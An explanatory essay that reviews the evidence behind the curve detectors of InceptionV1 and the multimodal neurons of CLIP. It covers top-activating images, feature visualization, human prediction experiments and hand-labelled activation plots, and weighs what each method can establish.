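# How well validated were the curve detectors of InceptionV1 and the multimodal neurons of CLIP?

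## The two findings and the claims made for them

An image-recognition network consists of thousands of small computing units, which researchers call neurons by loose analogy with the brain. Training adjusts the connections between neurons until the network's final answers are right, but it doesn't assign a role to any particular neuron. A central question of interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, is whether individual neurons still develop roles that a person could describe.

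Two findings are often cited as evidence that some individual neurons are understandable. Researchers at OpenAI published both in *Distill*, an online machine learning journal. In 2020 they described neurons that respond to curved lines in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) reported neurons in a newer model, CLIP, that respond to a person or theme in photographs, drawings and written words. Some readers conclude only that a certain neuron detects curves. Others conclude that neural networks in general can be understood neuron by neuron, which could easily be wrong even if the narrower conclusion is right.

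### The two networks

Szegedy, Liu and colleagues built InceptionV1 for the 2014 ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and described it in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). The network has 22 layers, nearly all of them convolutional. A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image, so each neuron detects the same pattern everywhere. "Neuron" in this literature therefore means one channel of a layer, with a single output number at each position. The layer that matters most for the curve finding, mixed3b, has 480 channels, each with outputs on a 28 by 28 grid. A neuron's receptive field is the patch of the image that can affect one of its outputs.

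The arithmetic inside a neuron is simple. At position $p$, a neuron in a plain convolutional layer computes

$$z(p) = b + \sum_j \sum_d w_j(d)\, a_j(p+d),$$

where $a_j$ is the output of neuron $j$ in the layer before, $w_j(d)$ is the weight on that neuron at offset $d$, and $b$ is a constant. The number $z$ is the pre-activation. The neuron then passes on $z$ if it is positive and zero otherwise, and researchers say that the neuron "fires" when the result is above zero. They often plot $z$ itself, because a negative value still shows how far the neuron was from firing.

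CLIP has no fixed list of categories. Its vision side turns an image into a list of numbers, and its language side does the same for a piece of text. For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the two sides together on 400 million images from the internet and the text that came with them. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ images and their $N$ texts, and makes the number lists more similar within the $N$ true pairs and less similar within the $N^2 - N$ false pairs. Their batch size of 32,768 gives about a billion false pairs per step.

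CLIP can be used as a zero-shot classifier by writing a short description of each candidate category and picking the one closest to the image. It matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard classifier, on ImageNet without training on any of the 1.28 million labelled images in ImageNet's training set.

Captions mention politicians, moods and holidays as well as objects, and pictures on the internet often contain printed words, so this kind of training rewards a vision system for recognizing far more than shapes. Goh and colleagues studied only the vision side, so when they report that a neuron responds to the word "spider", they mean that it responds to a picture of the word. They worked mostly on a mid-sized version called RN50x4, particularly its last convolutional layer, which has about 2,560 neurons.

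### Features, circuits and neurons with several meanings

Most of the vocabulary for both findings comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that opened the group's series on InceptionV1. The essay defines a feature as a quantity the network computes from its input. A meaningful feature is one that tracks a property people can articulate, such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear. Either a single neuron or a weighted combination of neurons can carry a feature. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them.

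Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, and Olah and colleagues call these polysemantic. Their standard example is a neuron in a later layer of InceptionV1 that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They don't count a neuron that fires for dog heads facing either left or right as polysemantic, because the two cases share one meaning. The distinction depends on human judgement about which things belong together. That judgement is uncontroversial for dog heads but more debatable in CLIP, where the things said to belong together may be a spider and Spider-Man.

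### Why curves

Mixed3b contains ten neurons that the group calls curve detectors. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries near a preferred orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels in an input image 224 pixels wide. As a curve rotates away from that orientation, the neuron's response gradually fades and another of the ten begins to fire. The neurons respond slightly more when the two sides of the curve differ in colour, or when short lines stick out from it at right angles. Neurons for circles, spirals and S-shapes do not count as curve detectors, since those shapes only contain curves as parts. InceptionV1 was trained only to classify images into 1,000 categories and never received a label for "curve".

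The months of work on ten neurons out of 480 were a response to a disagreement that Olah and colleagues describe. Many researchers treated the existence of meaningful neurons as almost trivial, while others thought that people had misread the earlier examples. A neuron that looks like an object detector might instead track a texture that often accompanies the object. Some papers suggested that networks rely mainly on texture or on patterns too faint for people to notice. Another worry was that meaningful neurons, where they exist, matter less to the network than the unintelligible ones.

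Curves suited this dispute for several reasons. Nearly everyone accepts that the first layer of a vision network contains edge detectors, and a curve is only slightly more complex than an edge, so someone who doubts that ear detectors exist might still be persuaded that curve detectors do. An experimenter can also draw any number of artificial curves and know the exact radius and orientation of each. Finally, the curve detectors are close enough to the input that someone can trace every chain of connections back to the pixels.

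These are good reasons to pick curves as a test case, but also to expect them to be easier to understand than most of what a network computes. Olah and colleagues found similar-looking neurons in several other vision networks, including AlexNet and VGG19, but called this evidence anecdotal.

### Spider-Man, Donald Trump and Halle Berry

The CLIP neurons, by contrast, are in the last convolutional layer of the vision side. The best known is the Spider-Man neuron, number 244 in that layer. It responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him, real spiders and the printed word "spider".

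Donald Trump is the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined. The neuron fires for photographs, caricatures and effigies of him and for his campaign hats, and more weakly for associates such as Mike Pence. Dozens of neurons correspond to emotions, and one for happiness responds to smiles and words like "joy". Others correspond to regions of the world and respond to place names, architecture, typical clothing, local faces and even the region's location on an unlabelled world map.

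The article presents all this through a comparison with the human brain. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted to locate the source of their seizures. One unit in one patient's hippocampus fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and the letters of her name. It did not fire for other people dressed as Catwoman.

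Goh and colleagues compared the Spider-Man neuron with this one, and with an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to faces in photographs but not appreciably to drawings or text. OpenAI opened its announcement with the same parallel. According to the article's contribution notes, Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh came across the Spider-Man neuron while looking through the images that excite each neuron most, and Nick Cammarata made the connection to the brain.

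The comparison with human neurons helps explain what "multimodal" means, but it is very weak evidence about CLIP, and the biology is less tidy than the famous example suggests. Of the 993 units that Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded, 132 responded to at least one picture, 51 responded consistently to different pictures of the same person or thing, and only 8 responded to both a person and that person's written name. The researchers said they did not mean to imply that single neurons code uniquely for one thing. Some units responded to more than one individual. If each cell responded to only one, the researchers would have been very unlikely to find that person in a half-hour session with fewer than a hundred pictures.

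More recent recordings are consistent with this. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (Niediek, Reber and colleagues, 2026) reports 314 units that responded to exactly one of the pictures shown, 86 of which also responded to the matching written name. In *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) describe a neuron that fired for Jennifer Aniston and her *Friends* co-star Lisa Kudrow but not for the rest of the cast. They interpret this as a trace of personal experience. It looks somewhat like the Trump neuron's weaker response to Mike Pence, though CLIP can learn such links only from captions.

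Neuroscientists also disagree about what these human cells respond to. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* reports cells that fire for whatever falls within some region of a space of visual features, which would make visual similarity the driving factor. Arruda and Quian Quiroga reject a similar proposal by Cao and colleagues, partly because that study showed each picture only once and partly because the responses, at about 438 milliseconds, came too late to be perceptual. So researchers have not settled, for either the human cells or CLIP's multimodal neurons, whether a cell responds to the concept or to something that usually comes with it.

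Later work has compared whole networks with brain regions. In *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus*, Choksi, VanRullen and colleagues (2022) found that networks trained on both images and text account for brain-scan patterns in the hippocampus better than networks trained on only one of them. Because this result concerns entire networks and large patches of tissue, it doesn't establish whether neuron 244 represents Spider-Man. Goh and colleagues were wary of the term "concept neurons" because they thought it might lead people to read too much into the artificial neurons. They preferred to think of each neuron as a visual version of a topic.

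### Six claims in place of one

*Zoom In* promised a separate article on whether the curve detectors really detect curves. When the group published that article later in 2020, they divided the claim that a neuron detects curves into four separate claims.

Causality is the claim that the curve itself makes the neuron fire, rather than something that often appears with curves. Many of the photographs that most strongly activate one closely studied detector, channel 379 of mixed3b, show clocks. If the neuron were responding to clock faces, it would still look like a curve detector in such photographs, but the causal claim would be false.

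The group's second claim, generality, is that the neuron responds to curves over a wide range of radii, regardless of colour, brightness or texture. A neuron that fired for thin black arcs on white paper but not for the rim of a coffee cup would not be general, even though curves did cause it to fire.

A neuron is pure if it has no second, unrelated function. The cat-and-car neuron is not pure. Neither would be a neuron that fires nearly always for curves but once in ten thousand images for patches of fur. Such a rare second function is hard to rule out because someone has to come across one of the fur images to notice it.

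The family claim concerns all ten neurons together: between them they cover every orientation. It would be false if all ten preferred arcs that open downwards. (The real set does leave some gaps, which other neurons partly fill.)

Readers of a showcase tend to add two more claims without noticing. One is that the network uses the feature. A neuron could pass all four of the tests above while later layers gave its output almost no weight, so that switching it off changed no classifications. The other is that the feature is typical. The ten curve detectors are about 2 per cent of the neurons in mixed3b, and they would be just as easy to interpret if the other 470 were impossible to interpret. Olah and colleagues do claim something close to typicality, that neurons, or in some cases combinations of them, are usually understandable. They base this on thousands of hours spent looking at individual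 neurons, and the curve detectors can only illustrate it.

The same claims apply to CLIP with some adjustment. For the Trump neuron, causality is the claim that Trump, rather than lecterns and flags, causes the response. Generality means that the neuron responds to him across photographs, caricatures and lettering, which is a much stronger claim than that a curve detector responds regardless of colour. Purity is less clearly defined, because if a response to Mike Pence counts as part of the neuron's meaning, it is hard to say in advance what would count as unrelated. The family claim has no real counterpart, since Goh and colleagues sorted neurons by hand into groups such as holidays and brands and did not suggest that any group covers its subject completely.

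### The seven arguments of *Zoom In*

For the curve detectors, Olah and colleagues offered seven arguments, which they recommended as a general toolkit for testing other features too.

1. Feature visualization: when an optimization procedure adjusts an image to make a curve detector fire as strongly as possible, the result is reliably a picture of curves.
2. Dataset examples: the ImageNet photographs that excite the neuron most contain curves in the expected orientation, and those that excite it moderately tend to contain imperfect or tilted ones.
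3. Synthetic examples: the neuron fires for artificial curves near its preferred orientation and does not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners.
4. Joint tuning: as an experimenter rotates a photograph that excites one detector, that detector gradually goes quiet and the next one in the family starts to fire.
5. Feature implementation: the weights leading into the neuron amount to a recognizable procedure for finding curves.
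6. Feature use: the neurons that draw on the curve detectors respond to things that naturally involve curves, such as circles and spirals.
7. Handwritten circuits: a person who understands that procedure can set all the weights by hand and get neurons that behave much like the originals.

In March 2020 these were summaries of work still to appear. The hand-built version, for instance, came out the following January. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) showed that the artificial neurons tracked the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. Olah and colleagues drew a fairly careful conclusion from the seven: curves make these neurons fire, each neuron has its own orientation, and any other stimulus that sets them off must be rare or have a weaker effect. They added that this meets the standard of evidence in neuroscience. That is probably true, but the standard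 is modest for an experimenter who, unlike a neuroscientist, can read and change every connection in the system.

The researchers applied only part of this programme to CLIP's neurons. Feature visualizations and top-activating images exist for every neuron in RN50x4, and the researchers also fed the network pictures of printed words, a form of synthetic example. For three neurons, including the Trump neuron, they labelled hundreds of images by hand across the whole range of activation. They studied how the network uses its neurons by tracing which ones contribute to particular classifications. The same article also reported typographic attacks, in which written words placed in an image change how the model classifies it. But the researchers did not work out from the weights how the network builds a Spider-Man neuron, or build one by hand. Joint tuning was not really feasible, because no parameter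 changes Spider-Man smoothly into a neighbouring concept.

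## Top-activating images and optimized images

Researchers can collect the images that excite a neuron most, and optimize a new image to excite it, without any prior idea of what the neuron detects. They can therefore do both automatically for every neuron in a network, and most studies of individual vision neurons begin this way. For a typical holiday or brand neuron in CLIP, the only other published evidence is a list of the printed English words that excite it most.

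### Collecting the strongest examples

To find a neuron's top-activating examples, a researcher runs every image in a dataset through the network and records the neuron's output at each position. They reduce these outputs to one number per image, usually the largest or the average, then sort the images by that number and keep the top few. It often helps to crop each image to the receptive field of the position where the output peaked. Someone then looks at the images and names what they have in common.

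Most of the risk is in naming the feature a neuron responds to. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, give the example of a neuron that responds to feathers. Nearly all its top images would show birds, so beaks, claws or blue sky would fit the images just as well. The clocks among the top images for channel 379 pose the same problem.

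The choice of dataset can mislead too. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed this for BERT, a language model, by comparing the ten sentences from each of four collections that most activated a given neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about what various songs mean. Those from Wikipedia reported events and began with a date, and those from novels described characters pulling documents and business cards out of briefcases and pockets. Each list on its own would have supported a different, confident label.

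To see how common this was, the researchers labelled lists without knowing whether each contained top-activating or random sentences. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the lists for neurons and 14 per cent of the random lists. But across the four collections they found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron. They also made lists for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of neurons, and 82 per cent of those lists had a pattern. So a shared theme among a neuron's top examples did not show that the neuron was special. This is partly because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences in a collection that lie furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another.

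It isn't clear how far this carries over to vision. Goh and colleagues had the impression that CLIP's neurons are easier to interpret than random directions, but they did not present this as a measurement. The choice of dataset could still matter for CLIP. ImageNet has several categories for spiders and none for Spider-Man, so someone who searched only ImageNet might well label neuron 244 a spider detector. The choice of dataset is less likely to mislead someone labeling curve detectors, because almost any collection of photographs contains curves.

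### Optimizing an image

Feature visualization does away with the dataset. If $f(x)$ is the neuron's activation on image $x$, the aim is to find the image that makes $f(x)$ as large as possible. The procedure starts from random noise and repeats a small step, which *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes as

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}.$$

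The derivative gives how much the activation would change if each pixel, taken separately, became slightly brighter, and $\eta$ sets the step size. Unlike in training, the network's weights stay fixed and the image changes. The function has many peaks, so the procedure finds a local maximum and may miss higher ones.

Optimizing an image only to excite a neuron usually produces a noisy, unrecognizable texture. Researchers therefore use regularization, meaning any technique that pushes the image towards something recognizable. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several such techniques because earlier images had been hard to make out. A common one shifts and rotates the image slightly at random during optimization, so that only patterns that still excite the neuron after small movements build up. Both the curve and the CLIP studies use the method of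 *Feature Visualization* (2017), an earlier *Distill* article.

A diversity term can help show the different things a neuron responds to. The researcher optimizes a batch of images together and rewards differences between them, so the batch for the cat-and-car neuron may include both a cat and a car. More diversity generally lowers the activation. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel searched for the largest diversity weight at which the images still activated the neuron at least as much as any photograph in the dataset. Each batch took at least 2,500 steps and between two and 90 minutes on a graphics card.

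They also found that settings tuned for InceptionV1, the network that contains the curve detectors, did not transfer well to other networks. Goh and colleagues had trouble getting image optimization to work on the largest CLIP models, and did not know why.

### What the causal argument establishes

Olah and colleagues argue that optimized images establish a causal link, because everything in such an image is there to make the neuron fire more. A photograph of a clock, by contrast, contains numerals because clocks have them, whether or not they make the neuron fire. In their view, optimized images and dataset examples together already make quite a strong argument about what a neuron detects.

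Optimizing an image to activate channel 379 produces an arc. If the channel responded to clock faces, the optimized image would probably contain hands or numerals. The result shows that an arc-like pattern is sufficient to activate the channel without a clock present, which photographs of clocks cannot show.

The word "everything" is too strong, though, because regularization also shapes the image, and researchers choose it partly for how the results look. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) objects that hand-designed regularization may introduce biases from outside the network. A bias towards smooth, continuous lines would be a problem for a study of curves. Such a bias can't fully explain the results, since the same method produces whiskers and shiny car fronts for other neurons in InceptionV1.

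There is a larger gap between showing that a pattern is enough to excite a neuron and showing that the neuron detects that pattern. Optimization seeks a peak in activation, so it may never produce a second kind of stimulus that excites the neuron somewhat less. The diversity term helps when the two stimuli excite the neuron about equally. With this term, optimizing for the curve detectors still produced curves every time, which is good evidence that none of the ten responds as strongly to something else. It is little evidence about whether any of them also fires weakly for another stimulus, such as fur.

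Dataset examples partly fill the gap, because they would reveal a second strong stimulus if the dataset contained it. But neither a top-ten list nor an optimized image shows what causes weaker responses, which need a separate test. Together, the two methods provide good evidence that curves excite the neuron most, but much weaker evidence that it responds only to curves.

### Choosing a theme for the image

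CLIP's neurons are harder to visualize because a single neuron may respond to a photograph, a drawing and a printed word. Ordinary optimization tends to jumble these together or show only one of them. Goh and colleagues addressed this with faceted feature visualization, which lets the researcher visualize one chosen theme at a time.

The researcher collects images of a theme, such as faces, and trains a linear probe to tell them apart from ordinary photographs. The probe is a simple classifier that works from the activations of an earlier layer. The optimization then maximizes

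$$f(g(x)) + w^{T}\big(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\big).$$

Here $g$ turns the image into the earlier layer's activations, $f$ computes the neuron's activation from them, and $w$ holds the probe's weights. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two lists entry by entry.

The first term is the ordinary objective. In the second, the gradient $\nabla f(g(x))$ measures how strongly each earlier activation affects the neuron, so its product with $g(x)$ estimates how much each activation contributes to the neuron's response to the current image. The probe's weights then raise the image's score for contributions typical of faces and lower it for those typical of other photographs.

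A simpler formula, $f(g(x)) + w^{T}g(x)$, would reward any face, even one that didn't help activate the neuron. Goh and colleagues got far better images when they included the gradient, and they believe it filters out activations irrelevant to the neuron.

Even so, the experimenter chose the theme. A face in the happiness neuron's face-themed image is no evidence that the neuron responds to faces, because the objective favored faces. The differences in expression between neurons are more informative. The example faces came from general collections, and the same theme produced smiling faces for one neuron, crying faces for another and wide-eyed faces for a third. A smile alone would mean little, since smiles are common in portrait photographs.

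A neuron for southern Africa is an even better example. One early visualization of it contained the word "Imbewu", the title of a South African television drama. The researchers had not known the word, so they can hardly have steered the image towards it.

A themed image doesn't measure how strongly the neuron responds to the theme. A neuron that responds only slightly to faces might still yield a convincing face. For their overview of CLIP's neurons, Goh and colleagues picked whichever kind of visualization best illustrated each neuron. This is a sensible way to illustrate a label, but it can't also test whether the label is correct.

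### Can people predict activations from these images?

If the images explain a neuron, someone who has studied them should be able to predict how the neuron will respond to a new image. Researchers at the University of Tübingen and their collaborators have tested this several times, first on InceptionV1.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed ten participants nine reference images that strongly activated a channel and nine that did the opposite. The participants then saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and had to pick the one that strongly activated the channel. They were right 82 per cent of the time with optimized reference images and 92 per cent with top-activating photographs. With no reference images, they scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

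The optimized images helped, but plain photographs, which the researchers had meant as a baseline, helped more. One could object that photographs have an unfair advantage when the test pictures are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation should account for behaviour on natural images. This seems fair, but it doesn't address the narrower use of an optimized image to separate curves from clocks.

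A second experiment, with 23 participants, confirmed the advantage of photographs. It also compared random channels with ones picked for looking interpretable, most of them from the 2017 article's selection. People did only slightly better on the hand-picked channels, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is slight evidence that published visualizations are not unusually flattering, but the study was small.

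Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) later tested the causal claim directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took photographs that strongly activated an InceptionV1 channel, made two copies of each, and covered part of each copy with a plain square 90 pixels wide. The square went where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to say which copy activated the channel more, which they could work out if they knew what caused the activation.

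Fifty people took part in each of five conditions. The group that saw no reference images scored 60 per cent. The four groups that saw optimized images, photographs, a mixture, or photographs blurred except for the crucial patch scored between 66 and 68 per cent. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible would have scored 63 per cent. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the participants. People did no better with optimized images than with photographs, as they should have if optimized images isolate causes in a way that photographs can't.

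I would not read this as a verdict on the curve detectors.

The experiment hid parts of images with a fixed square, which is a crude way to hide a thin arc, and it tested a random sample of channels, some much easier than others. It still undermines the general assumption that a clear-looking image tells us what makes a neuron fire.

The 2023 study by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel collected about 76,000 usable responses on nine networks, including InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) and two versions of CLIP. People scored around 80 per cent on every network when they had photographs as references, and no network was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. Optimized images were less helpful than photographs wherever the researchers tested them. In the two CLIP networks, unlike most of the others, later layers were clearly easier to interpret than earlier ones. This is mildly encouraging for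 the Spider-Man neuron, which is in a late layer, though neither network was the RN50x4 model that Goh and colleagues studied.

The scores depended heavily on using extreme test pictures. For one ordinary network and one version of CLIP, the researchers repeated the task with pictures around the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell close to chance when they were optimized images.

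Even the scores on the easy task are probably too high. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the exciting reference images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the neuron. Participants still scored 60.0 per cent on one network and 53.6 per cent on another, because they could rule out whichever test picture resembled the non-exciting references. The control did not include InceptionV1, so we don't know how much lower the 82 and 92 per cent should be. Borowski and colleagues removed this shortcut in one condition by showing a single exciting image and no non-exciting ones. Scores there were about 65 per cent with an optimized image and 73 per cent with a photograph, but a single image also gives people less information about the neuron.

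Colin and colleagues instead asked people to click on the part of a new image where a feature appears, or to describe the feature in words. They tested features extracted with sparse autoencoders, which express a network's activations as sums of a few learned directions, so the results do not apply to individual neurons. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, CLIP scored 79.7 and a network of the same size trained on labelled images scored 86. Confidence is evidently a poor guide to understanding, since people felt most confident describing the features of a third network, DINOv2, which had the lowest clicking score of the six tested.

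None of these experiments was designed to test the ten curve detectors or the Spider-Man neuron. Cost is no longer much of an obstacle, because *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes a way to cut the estimated cost of a large human study of neuron explanations from $108,000 to $720.

### When the image and the behaviour come apart

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that optimized images can misrepresent what a unit responds to. This is a separate problem from the low scores, which might mean only that people are bad at reading optimized images. The researchers added a small circuit to InceptionV1 containing a classifier that tells photographs from optimized images. The circuit passes on the output of, say, a feather unit when the input is a photograph, and the output of an unrelated unit when it is an optimized image. The resulting unit responds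 to feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a doughnut.

The researchers did this to the whole final layer, and could make the visualizations show the Mona Lisa. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. In another network they made all 512 units of a layer produce nearly identical visualizations with no loss of accuracy. This second method needs no classifier. Optimized images usually produce much larger activations than photographs do, so the researchers added weights that have no effect until the activation exceeds the natural range.

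Nobody tampered with the original InceptionV1 or with CLIP, so these demonstrations show only that such a mismatch is possible. A check that Geirhos and colleagues ran on the unmodified InceptionV1 is more troubling. They used images optimized for units in the final layer, where the correct answer is known because each unit stands for one category. At every layer, they compared the activations from an optimized image with those from real photographs of the same category. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same category and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories. The optimized images scored near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network. The network apparently processes them largely differently from photographs before reaching the right output.

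It is unclear how much this matters for the curve detectors, which the check did not cover. They are early in the network, so an image has far fewer layers in which to take a different route. The concern seems greater for neurons near the end of a deep network, such as CLIP's multimodal neurons, but the check did not cover those either.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on how well a unit's response to other images can be predicted from the images that excite it most and least and the activation for each. Guessing the midpoint of those two activations is never wrong by more than half the range. For neural networks in general, no other method using the same information can guarantee a smaller error, because some other unit will always have the same two extremes but respond differently enough to other images to exceed any smaller bound.

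This is a worst case and does not make the curve detectors suspect, but confidence in them has to rest on evidence other than the optimized images. There is plenty of such evidence for the curve detectors and much less for most of the CLIP neurons. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore rather than to confirm, and always alongside dataset images, though they note that those can be manipulated too. Much of the tour of CLIP's neurons did not go beyond exploration.

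Newer methods try to make optimized images look more like real photographs, often by using an image generator. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* criticizes versions that steer the generator with text prompts, because turning an image into a prompt loses information, and proposes a method intended to avoid that loss. However, realism weakens the causal argument, because as the generator supplies more of the picture, less of it is there because it excites the neuron. A perfectly realistic optimized image of a clock would leave the same doubt about what excites the neuron as a photograph of a clock.

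## Labelling images across the full range of activation

To find out what causes a neuron's weaker responses, researchers have to look at images that excite it moderately, slightly and not at all, and record what they contain.

Cammarata and colleagues labelled images across the full range of activation for one curve detector in 2020, and Goh and colleagues adapted the method for three neurons in CLIP. The researchers divide the neuron's activation range into equal bins and draw the same number of images at random from each. A person then sorts the images into categories without seeing the activations. The researchers plot the share of each category in each bin. This conditional probability plot estimates the probability that an image belongs to a category, given how strongly it activates the neuron.

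Each bin supplies the same number of images because strong activations are so rare that an ordinary random sample would contain hardly any. For CLIP, filling the most extreme bins meant checking millions of images. Labellers don't see the activations, because someone who knew that an image had excited a curve detector would probably look harder for a curve. They still know the hypothesis, since the categories come from it, and can often guess which images excite the neuron.

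### Eight hundred images for one curve detector

The curve study applied the method to channel 379 of mixed3b, written 3b:379. This neuron fires in about 11 per cent of cases. Its average pre-activation is about −200, so it is usually well short of firing. Positive activations become exponentially less frequent as they get larger.

Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers, labelled over 800 images from bins 100 units wide. He counted an image as a curve if it contained an arc that crossed most of the image's width and was close to the neuron's preferred orientation. An imperfect curve had a clear defect, such as being too flat or having a corner. An opposing curve was more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation, and an unrelated image had no curve.

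The categories separated well by activation. Strong activations reliably came from curves, and weaker ones typically came from imperfect curves. Images with activations near zero tended to show straight lines or no arc, and the most negative pre-activations came from opposing curves. This pattern is good evidence against a neuron that responds to curves at high activations and to something unrelated at lower ones.

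The labelling is weaker evidence against a rare second function. If 1 per cent of all images at some activation level showed fur, a bin of 40 labelled images from that level would include none of them about two times in three. The group claims only that any second function would have to be rare, which seems right.

The result was more awkward when the group took account of how common each activation level is, because most of the images Cammarata had labelled as curves then represented cases where the neuron fired weakly or not at all. Strong activations were too rare to be visible on the plot.

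### Weighting by activation

Precision is the share of images exciting a neuron that contain the feature, and recall is the share of images containing the feature that excite the neuron. Precision is excellent at the strong end of the plot, but the awkward result suggests poor recall. The researchers attributed that result at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of curves. They left out a precision-recall curve because labelling errors could dominate it.

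They proposed a different way to judge which activations matter. If $p(a)$ is the frequency of activation $a$, they weighted each level by $a\,p(a)$, its contribution to the neuron's average output. The share of that output due to a category $C$ is then

$$\frac{\sum_a a\,p(a)\,P(C\mid a)}{\sum_a a\,p(a)}.$$

For curves and imperfect curves together, the share was 55 per cent.

An invented example shows what the weighting does. Suppose someone runs 10,000 image patches through a curve detector, with these results:

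| Response | Patches | Activation | Labelled as curves |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 8,900 | 0 | 89 (1%) |
| Weak | 1,000 | 40 | 100 (10%) |
| Strong | 100 | 600 | 90 (90%) |

About two thirds of the labelled curves produce a weak response or none. Curves make up only 190, or 17 per cent, of the 1,100 patches that make the neuron fire, but they account for 58 per cent of the total activation. The weak patches contribute 1,000 × 40 = 40,000 units of activation, of which 4,000 come from curves. The strong patches contribute 100 × 600 = 60,000, of which 54,000 come from curves.

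Counting this way makes sense because the next layer takes weighted sums of these activations, so an activation of 600 adds fifteen times as much as one of 40. The group also pointed out that some parts of a network pass on only the largest activation in a neighbourhood, which would make strong activations count for even more.

It's less clear that $a\,p(a)$ is the right weighting. A later neuron can cancel out a constant input by adjusting its own constant term, so variation in the activation arguably matters more than its average. Weighting by the square of the activation would crudely reflect this, and it raises the share in the invented example to 87 per cent. But a later neuron close to its firing threshold may depend on a small input, and one far above the threshold may not need all of a large input. Switching the neuron off and measuring the change would test more directly which activations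 matter.

A larger problem is that images that don't activate the neuron get a weight of zero, so the curves it misses don't count against it. The weighting is a reasonable way to measure what accounts for the neuron's output, but it can't show whether many curves leave the neuron silent, which was the original concern.

The 55 per cent figure is modest, since the other 45 per cent of the output came from images in which the labeller saw no suitable curve. The group attributed this share to labelling errors and to noisy images that made the neuron misfire.

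### Finding the curves that the labeller missed

The group had some evidence of labelling errors. A neuron's pre-activation is a weighted sum, so its terms give the exact contribution of every neuron in the previous layer, a breakdown called attribution. For a given image, the group used these contributions to optimize a new picture showing what had raised or lowered 3b:379's activation.

Attribution can help with the clock problem by showing whether the rim or the numerals caused the response. The group reported that the curves caused it. They also made attribution pictures for images that had excited the neuron but that Cammarata had not labelled as curves or imperfect curves, and many revealed subtle curves. After hundreds of images, Cammarata had been seeing afterimages and could no longer tell a faint curve from an illusion. The group concluded that the neuron was a superhuman curve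 detector in these cases.

That may well be true, but an attribution picture is weak evidence for it because the picture is computed from the same weights and activations that made the neuron fire. If a patch of fur made 3b:379 fire by activating a few curve-like neurons in the previous layer, the picture would probably show a curve there too. It would show why the neuron fired, but a reader couldn't tell from it that the neuron had fired by mistake.

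Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they test diagnostic tools. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes incorporation bias, which makes a test look more accurate than it is because the test forms part of the standard used to judge it. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, says that rechecking only the cases where the test and the standard disagree is typically not recommended, because it produces biased estimates. In the curve study, every correction that the group described favoured the neuron, because an image that had counted against it turned out to contain a curve. The 55 per cent figure seems to have avoided this bias, since the group offered labelling errors as an explanation for the remainder.

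A safer check would use several labellers and recheck images from every bin, whether or not the label agreed with the neuron, because human error is large enough to make this worthwhile. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) paid online workers to mark which images contained clear concepts such as lizards, and estimated an error rate of 13 per cent. If a concept appears in 1 per cent of images and workers err independently at that rate, an image that two workers mark as positive has only about a 31 per cent chance of containing it. With three positive ratings, the chance is about 75 per cent. Oikarinen and colleagues improved their estimates by combining the ratings with predictions from a separate image-and-text model, which avoids using the tested network to correct its own score.

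Cammarata was presumably more careful than the average online worker, but was the only labeller, so we cannot know how often a second person would have agreed.

### Three neurons in CLIP

The same labeller made all three CLIP plots. The article's contribution notes credit Cammarata with labelling more than 1,500 images for them.

About 650 of those images were for the Trump neuron. Goh and colleagues measured its activation in standard deviations from zero, and over 90 per cent of the images above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. Values this high occur because neuron activations have much thicker tails than a normal distribution. The curve detector was comparably reliable at high activations, although "related to Trump" is a looser category than an arc of a certain orientation.

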